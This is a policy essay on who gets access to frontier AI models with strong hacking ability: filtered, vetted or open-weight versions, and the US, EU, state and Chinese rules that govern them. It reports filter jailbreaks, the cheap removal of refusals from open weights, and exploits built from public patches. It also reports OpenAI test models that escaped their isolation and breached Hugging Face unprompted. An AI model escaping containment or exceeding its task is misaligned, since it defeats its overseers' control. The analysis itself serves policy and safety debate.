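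Defenders also keep access to better models than most attackers have. Toner thinks this helps in some cases, but only if someone uses the better model. It may help least in biology, because producing a new vaccine or a stockpile of masks takes physical work that no model can do. The lag in biology also looks short. The safety group SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and the model refused none of the dual-use ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The evidence for biology is much thinner than the evidence for hacking.

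AISI's new ranges give some idea of what preparation can achieve. Both models sometimes broke into Doing Life, which met baseline security guidance, but neither broke into Zero Energy, which had no known weaknesses. An organisation that used the summer and autumn to reach the higher standard would have been much safer from an attacker using K3.1 Pro, though not from one using GPT-6 Astra.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

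Defenders seem to have used the time. Fasano and colleagues report that partners in Project Glasswing found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in publicly disclosed software flaws after Mythos arrived. The spike is somewhat better evidence than the count of vulnerabilities found, because disclosed flaws have often been repaired.

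Neither number measures how much safer users became, because a discovery protects them only after a maintainer has written a fix and they have installed it. The counts are also uncertain. Signals reported that different sources put the number of bugs Mythos had found in Mozilla's software at 271 or 3. The sources were presumably counting different things.

Publishing a repair can even help attackers until users receive it. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so a repair appears in the published code before it reaches users' computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this code and up to 48 hours to work out what each repair was for and attack the version that people were still using. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The resulting web page would have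 let the attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened it.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the team spent over $100,000 on building a realistic test and running early trials. The published repair was rarely enough for an attack by itself. Other protections in the most recent versions of Firefox held until GLM-5.3 combined the repaired flaw with an unpublished one. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the team spent a similar amount, but the team did not try K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released.

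Giving defenders a head start with a restricted model can also help attackers. The more flaws defenders find, the more repairs they publish, and each repair gives someone with an open-weight model a clue to the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep repairs private until they can ship them, and avoid repairing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine those flaws. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week, but the fastest attack using GLM-5.3 took 12 hours.

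## How do developers justify who gets which version?

Restricting a model for a few months gives defenders time to repair software, but it also keeps useful abilities from people who would do no harm. Anthropic and OpenAI justify their access decisions mostly by the strength of their safeguards and the head start that restriction gives defenders. Developers that publish weights cite what attackers can already get and the benefits that a hosted model can't offer.

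### Safeguards that are good enough

In April 2026, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. The misuse risk of a hosted model depends on what users can get out of it as well as on what it can do.
2. Good enough safeguards stop users from getting seriously harmful help.
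3. Fable's safeguards are good enough, so the public may use it.

The first two steps are sound for a hosted model. The third depends on what counts as good enough, which both companies leave largely to judgement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets its first threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and it gives no figure for "significantly". Under the simpler rule in the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model past a threshold once it had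 put a named set of safeguards in place and tested the model again to confirm that it needed nothing stronger.

A higher threshold covers models that could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to stop even well-funded groups from reliably jailbreaking a model or misusing stolen weights. For its own models, it promises only to match or exceed the protections at the first threshold and apply them to more kinds of use. It justifies the difference by arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

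None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers hacking, although hacking was the company's main reason for keeping Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic separately aimed for Fable's hacking filters to make jailbreaks too slow and costly to use at scale. The UK AI Security Institute needed about two days to get several steps of an attack past those filters, and the policy has no standard for judging whether that is slow enough.

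OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers hacking. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" and needed stronger safeguards. A few weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework because Astra was close to that level. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing required. The revision may well have made the rules stricter, but it shows that a company can change its own safety rules shortly before applying them to a new model.

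Since November, OpenAI has also used safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Both companies thus ask their own experts for a convincing argument, and then judge it themselves:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report every three to six months | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders |
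| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, which may reject the group's advice |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

The people who decide who gets which version are also responsible for the company's sales. Outside testers can report a weakness, as the Institute did with Fable, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the Trust asks for one, or when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Even then, the reviewers have 30 days to comment and may finish after the model is in use.

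As internal checks, Anthropic shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, protects staff who report violations and pays for a yearly outside review. The review examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### When every step is small

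The safeguards argument cannot justify publishing weights, because whoever downloads them can remove the safeguards. For gpt-oss, OpenAI needed other grounds. One was that the model stayed below "High" even after OpenAI had retrained it to be dangerous. The other was its low marginal risk:

1. People can already download models that are nearly as capable.
2. Publishing another one therefore gives attackers little that they lack.
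3. If the release also brings real benefits, it is acceptable.

Kapoor and colleagues brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate about open models in 2024. They proposed it as a way to analyse evidence of misuse, and did not set a level below which a release is acceptable. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision, but it causes problems when many developers use it as a rule.

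Suppose a developer may publish any model that adds no more than 5% to the expected harm from what is already available. After ten such releases, expected harm could be 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 times its starting level, and after 20, almost 2.7 times. Every developer would have followed the rule without any of them deciding that the total was acceptable.

How much a new model appears to add depends on which model it is compared with. Constantin reported that the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored far higher than Kimi K3 on exploit writing, but no higher than DeepSeek's rival model. Moonshot could even have defended the uncut version as only a small advance on DeepSeek's model.

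A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares what people can do with a model's help to what they could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Increases from one model to the next therefore add up, however small each one is, and will eventually cross the threshold.

But a fixed limit on acceptable risk can also lead a developer to withhold a model when attackers can download one just as good. Withholding it achieves little unless other developers do the same. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, calling the situation a collective action problem. OpenAI had already made a similar change. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust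 its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under both policies, a developer can use weaker safeguards than it would otherwise need if its model adds little to the risk from models already available.

Anthropic makes this argument harder to use than an ordinary safety argument. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The company must also compare its models with its rivals', describe what it did to alert the public, and acknowledge when it considers the total risk high. These conditions make it harder to hide an increase in total risk that builds up through a series of small steps.

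Anthropic defines marginal risk against the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a rival's next release is avoidable if the rival can be persuaded to wait. If every developer treats the others' releases as certain, all of them will go ahead, including those that would have preferred a pause. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to delay development and release if it has a model that can automate AI research and no competitor is about to catch up. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise doesn't require a delay when the race is close.

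### Moonshot's three-month comparison

Moonshot makes a more specific version of the marginal-risk argument. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It defends K3.1 Pro by saying that the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By this reasoning, publishing the weaker model does not give attackers a new ability.

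Maier calls the argument serious but points out that it rests on Moonshot's own test, which outsiders cannot check. Later results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support part of the argument. OpenAI's newest models broke into a simulated network and K3.1 Pro could not, so it did not extend the frontier on that kind of task. But K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI treats as the closed frontier of June 2026, so on network attacks it looks level with the best closed model of four months earlier.

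A larger weakness is the word "public", because the public could use Fable 5 only with its filters on, whereas K3.1 Pro refused no requests in the British tests.

An invented example shows how much this changes the comparison. Suppose a closed model can solve 90% of a set of hacking tasks, but its filters let an attacker through only one time in 20:

- closed model: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of tasks solved
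- open model with no working safeguards: 81% of tasks solved

The open model is nine points behind in capability, but it gives an attacker 18 times as much. The true difference is probably smaller, because real filters fail more often against persistent attackers and few people have the hardware for a model as large as K3.1 Pro. Still, an argument about marginal risk has to compare what attackers can actually use, and Moonshot's comparison fails by that standard.

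The comparison makes more sense as a rule about timing, because a delay would give defenders the kind of buffer that Toner describes. Moonshot also argues that capability should spread gradually.

Three months is short notice, though, and many organisations would get no practice in that time. A company without vetted access to Mythos would gain comparable hacking skill on the same day as attackers. The rule also sets no upper limit on capability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so by December the three-month condition would no longer prevent a developer from publishing the weights of a model almost as good at hacking.

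Moonshot also has commercial reasons to publish. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that open weights let a company with too little hardware spread its influence, because other companies run the model for it. Moonshot can still sell access through its own service. These incentives don't make its argument wrong, but Moonshot, like Anthropic and OpenAI, judges its own safety case and stands to gain from a favourable answer.

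### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic and OpenAI give their strongest hacking tools to vetted users first, hoping those users will repair flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. The argument holds only if early access leads to repairs, most of the benefit reaches people outside the vetted group, and the developer can recognise a defender.

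The second premise holds best for shared software, where a repair by Microsoft or Mozilla makes everyone who installs the update safer. It holds less well for weaknesses inside an organisation's own network, because a repair by Microsoft doesn't fix a hospital's badly configured accounts. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) lists exposed administration pages, missing two-step logins, outdated software and accounts with too many privileges among the faults that let attackers into most networks. An organisation can find many of these faults without a frontier model, so lack of access to Mythos is only part of the reason they persist.

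The third premise gives the developer a lot of power. Anthropic's policy history (2026) includes a 2024 plan to judge applicants on their "overall trustworthiness" and on how beneficial their intended use is. Both criteria leave wide room for judgement. A large company with a legal department and past audit reports can show that it is trustworthy more easily than a small one. A freelance penetration tester cannot apply for the Anthropic tier that covers exploit development or for OpenAI's Red tier.

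An American company decides whether organisations outside the United States get access to a restricted version, and for Anthropic's highest tier the US government has a say too. Anthropic opened its biology programme to selected US organisations first, so laboratories elsewhere had to wait, even though some may have had equally good uses for it.

Anthropic decides which security firms may use Mythos for their own clients, and some of those firms compete with Claude Security, which Anthropic sells. This is a conflict of interest even if Anthropic never acts on it. Publishing clear reasons for refusals and allowing independent appeals would reduce it.

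Those who wait still have the public version, but its false alarms affect them disproportionately because their ordinary work looks like an attack. Saxe would solve this by making frontier hacking capability widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a fast response to abuse. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the systems under attack. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, and they are unlikely to rely on a monitored service when they can modify an open model that is only a few months behind.

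This is a strong argument against strict filters for abilities that open models already have, but a weaker one against filters for new abilities. When Mythos 5 came out in June, no open model was close to it at building exploits. An attacker who needs an exploit only once might accept the risk of losing an account. Saxe also relies on the fact that successful attacks had not risen sharply, and wrote in July, before much stronger open models appeared.

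The developers can reasonably reply to the complaint about gatekeeping that any rule short of opening the model to everyone will exclude some honest users, and that both companies have widened access since the spring. Products such as Claude Security can also give a small company some of the benefit without a vetting process. These points answer the complaint about small organisations better than the complaint about who decides on access.

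Vetting also checks only people's intentions. During internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the AI hosting company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's own people ran the tests, so checking their identity or purpose would not have prevented the breach. A restricted version can therefore need strong containment even when every user is honest.

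### The case for open weights

The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help defend itself. A defender under attack has good reasons to run a model on its own machines. It can have the model examine stolen passwords and malicious code without sending them to another company, and without a filter flagging the investigation as an attack. Moonshot makes a similar case for old software that rarely gets a security review. Epoch AI's researchers also used an open model, GLM-5.3, to find a Firefox flaw that Mozilla then fixed.

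OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter as they do in security. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a clinic could run it without sending patient records abroad. It scored 57.6% on HealthBench, a test of realistic medical conversations, which was nearly as good as o3 and clearly better than GPT-4o. OpenAI warns that the model does not replace a doctor.

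OpenAI's own figures suggest that the benefit would be uneven. On a general knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss scored an average of 81.3% and o3 scored 88.8%. The gap was 7.5 points on average, but 13.7 in Swahili and 15.6 in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. gpt-oss was therefore furthest behind in languages spoken in some of the places where a cheap local model might help most. People who have its weights can at least train it further in their own language, whereas o3's weights are not available to them.

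Independent research may be the best-supported benefit of open weights. AISI, which warns about their risks, also lists safety research among their advantages. Outside researchers were able to show that unlearning and tamper-resistant training often fail because they could retrain the models themselves. A developer could give selected researchers access to closed weights for the same purpose, but it would then choose who tests its claims.

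Advocates also argue that open weights keep a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. The suspension of Fable 5 in June shows the risk of depending on one company's service. However, open weights spread the power to use and alter a model more than the power to create one, because training a leading model still takes resources that few organisations have.

Saxe thinks this makes it dangerous for American companies to leave open models to Chinese developers. He imagines democracies running 80% of their AI on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, with those models executing commands on important servers. He accepts that stronger American open models would help some attackers, but thinks depending on China is much more dangerous. He doesn't estimate either risk. Even if he is right, his argument supports publishing competitive models but doesn't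 show that they need the strongest available hacking skills. Moonshot's experience suggests, though, that these skills are hard to leave out of a good coding model.

Openly released models can keep many of their benefits even if some capabilities are restricted. A clinic needs privacy and a researcher needs weights to study, but neither necessarily needs a model that writes exploits. Security work on locally run models does need one, so it conflicts most directly with attempts to limit access to hacking capabilities.

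The weight these benefits deserve also depends on how much harm open models do. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. A wave of serious software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly period of repairs.

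Lambert's comparison leaves out that, between April and the release of GLM-5.3, Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview to find software flaws, and software makers had time to start fixing them. If Mythos had been openly released in April, attackers would have had it before those repairs were made. The calm that followed GLM-5.3 might therefore mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the head start worked. The October disclosures do not settle the question, because a rise in reported flaws can come from defenders finding more of them.

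## How do governments treat different versions of one model?

Developers mostly judge their own reasons for releasing a model, but the US government overruled Anthropic's judgement in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both, although the only reported weakness was in Fable's filters. A rule can apply to a model's weights, all versions of the model, or a service as a company offers it. Filters and vetting make the most legal difference when the rule applies to the service.

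### Early American rules for weights

In 2024, NTIA reported to President Biden on whether to restrict open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence of marginal risk and stay ready to act.

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since foreign buyers could already download a more powerful model.

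The rule applied to weights regardless of any filters around them. It did not cover foreign customers' use of a hosted model. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### An order about capability

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". This definition depends on what a model can do, regardless of its filters, so a public version and a restricted version of one base model should be classified the same way.

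Developers of covered models could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" received the model. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. Developers could also choose those partners together with the government. For a model like Mythos, the review would come before even the release to vetted users. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

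### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable or Mythos, including foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Amazon's report of a way past Fable's filters had prompted the letter, but Lutnick gave no reason in it, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

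Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists two legal grounds for the letter, and neither depends on whether the model's filters work. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a rule against exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

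Commerce's decision to suspend Mythos as well as Fable makes sense if it was worried about the model's hacking ability in foreign hands. If it had been worried only about the filters, it could have suspended Fable alone, because Anthropic had already lifted the hacking filters for Mythos users and the jailbreak gave them nothing. On that view, the filters were the main reason to consider Fable safer than Mythos, and once officials doubted them, they saw both products as the same dangerous model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig read the letter in a similar way. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it warned clients not to assume that only products labelled Mythos were affected.

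The letter may be so broad partly because the decision was rushed. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

The letter also took a filtered model away from users in allied countries just as a less protected one became available. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the Chinese developer Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable, but no government could switch it off.

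In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick had found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners. Those safeguards presumably depended mostly on who used Mythos and how they protected their access.

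Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable and government researchers had tested it. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to both its models and its safeguards, so that they could test the public version as customers would receive it. Within three weeks, the government had acted first on the model, then on its users and then, it seems, on its filters.

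### Is using a hosted model an export?

A customer of a hosted model receives answers but not the weights. The rules on foreign nationals inside the United States cover the "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether providing answers counts as one. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not clearly have that power in June.

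Commerce could reply that access passes on some of the technology because it allows distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to giving someone a compiled program. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the program, but the rules don't treat sharing it as a release of the source code. This is a strong argument about the law as written, but distillation could still be harmful, and Congress may need to write a rule for it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

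Giving a foreign national the weights themselves would probably count as a release. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and weights that anyone can download have a good claim to that exemption. Export law therefore applies more clearly to weights a developer keeps private than to weights it has published.

### A licence in practice

On the day that Mythos partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request, and told officials who was taking part. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, which goes further than OpenAI's account. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

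Conner (2026) calls this a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, and makes the case at length in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional when Commerce had just forced Anthropic's models offline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June.

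A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But the same report describes officials deciding which organisations get early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves through Glasswing and Daybreak.

The letter to Anthropic required a licence, but the request to OpenAI did not. Two cases that each ended within weeks are also weak evidence of an established system. Still, "de facto licensing" is a fair name for the pressure on leading American developers, who have seen what might happen if they refuse. They face this pressure without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide. Conner gives the example of a president who secretly approves one political party as a "trusted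 partner" before an election and leaves out the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily check.

### Open models left out

In August, officials showed AI companies the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, a developer would limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include open models.

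Under these terms, a company may face a month of review if it keeps its weights private, but no review if it is about to publish equally capable ones. One defence of the exemption is that reviewing only American open models would burden the developers most willing to cooperate. A policy adviser told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a framework that depends on goodwill was never going to bind Moonshot or Alibaba. Another defence is that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, so testing those safeguards is pointless.

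MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the exemption for open models. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less because of the plan. He answers the point about removable safeguards by saying that fine-tuning can also strip them from closed models. However, a closed model's provider can police that fine-tuning. A better reply is that the government should test what an open model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The classified test in the June order is meant to measure capability, so it would suit open models well.

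MacCarthy would require Chinese models to pass a safety review before entering the American market, and would stop download sites and cloud companies from offering models that fail. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks that controls work only at the right chokepoints. Such a ban would keep most businesses away from a dangerous model and make it harder for casual attackers to find. It would do little to stop an attacker who already had a copy and the hardware to run it.

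Requiring a license to publish model weights would also raise a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections anyway.

### The European Union's single model

The EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose AI model however the developer puts it on the market, including through an app, a programming interface or a download. The developer must document the model for regulators, inform businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

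Open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform businesses. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer of a leading open-weight model therefore gains little from the exemption. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026.

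Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, nothing a developer does to a model after its first large training run makes it a new model. By this test, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model, and so are GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, even though OpenAI retrained the Cyber version to refuse less.

An outsider who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the larger gpt-oss model, a third is about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Researchers removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Someone who publishes an "uncensored" copy will therefore usually have none of a provider's duties, though the copy may be much more dangerous than the original. The threshold spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, but the computing power used to change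 a model is a poor measure of the risk the change adds.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, lets some models share an assessment. A developer may write one report for several models if readers could not understand the results for one without the others. It may also skip the usual independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already fully assessed and found acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the assessed model on relevant tests, and the developer must have no reason to expect new routes to serious harm. A full assessment of an unfiltered model could therefore support the release of a similar model with filters, but an assessment of the filtered model could not support the release of the unfiltered one.

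The Code also takes the method of release into account when it requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Its examples of safeguards include giving vetted users access first and initially withholding the weights, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The Code's security commitments do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, a baseline similar to that of the 2025 American rule.

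The Act lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall open weights, and they consider current governance frameworks poorly equipped to handle the resulting risks.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, whether as a hosted service, a restricted version or a download. Giving outsiders the model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

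The developer must publish a transparency report with each new model or "substantially modified" version. The law has no separate category for restricted versions, and it is unclear whether removing a filter counts as modifying the model at all. Retraining the model to refuse less, as OpenAI did for its Cyber models, more plausibly counts as a substantial modification.

California's SB 53 treats internal use separately. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and regularly send summaries to the state's emergency services office. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights, which serves no purpose once the weights are published.

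The law limits one form of the marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as an existing source, but not a rival's open-weight model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits apply to the developer, so they are not tied to the release of any one version.

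### China's rules for public services

China's main rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, every service must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A version provided to a few companies for internal work could therefore be exempt, even if it had fewer safeguards than the public version.

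The draft export controls of October 2026 concern AI hacking tools, and their effect on open weights would depend on how they define "hacking tool" and "export". If "hacking tool" means only software built for attacks, the controls would not cover a general coding model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it can write exploits. If the term covers any model with enough hacking ability, the effect would depend on whether publishing weights counts as exporting them. Requiring a licence for each foreign recipient would amount to a ban on publication, because a developer cannot check the nationality of everyone who downloads a public file. Developers would then have to publish only weaker models or find a way to remove hacking skill without ruining the model for programming.

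### One company under four sets of rules

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model turns out to be very good at hacking. The company sells a filtered version, gives vetted security firms access to an unfiltered one, and publishes the weights a year later. It earns over $500 million a year and also operates in the EU and China.

| Rules | Filtered version on sale | Unfiltered version lent to vetted users | Weights published |
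|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary review of up to 30 days, with export controls as a threat | The same review, and officials help choose the users | Outside the August framework |
| European Union | Full duties for a model with systemic risk | The same model, so the same duties | The same duties, but filters no longer count as protection |
| California | A transparency report before or at launch | Also a deployment, with a new report if the version is "substantially modified" | Also a deployment, but unchanged weights may need no new report |
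| China | Security assessment and registration | Possibly exempt, if the firms use it only internally | Anyone who builds a public service on it must register; the draft export controls might apply |

When the company publishes the weights, its strongest safeguards disappear and the American framework stops applying. California may not even require a new report, because the model itself has not changed. Of the four, the EU's rules address publication best, since the company would have to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable without its filters. Whether those rules would stop a dangerous release depends on how strictly the Commission enforces them, and its enforcement powers are only a few months old.

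The year of hosted use would at least give officials time to test the model and, if necessary, order a suspension, as Commerce did in June. If the company published the weights on the first day, the August framework would give American officials no review period.
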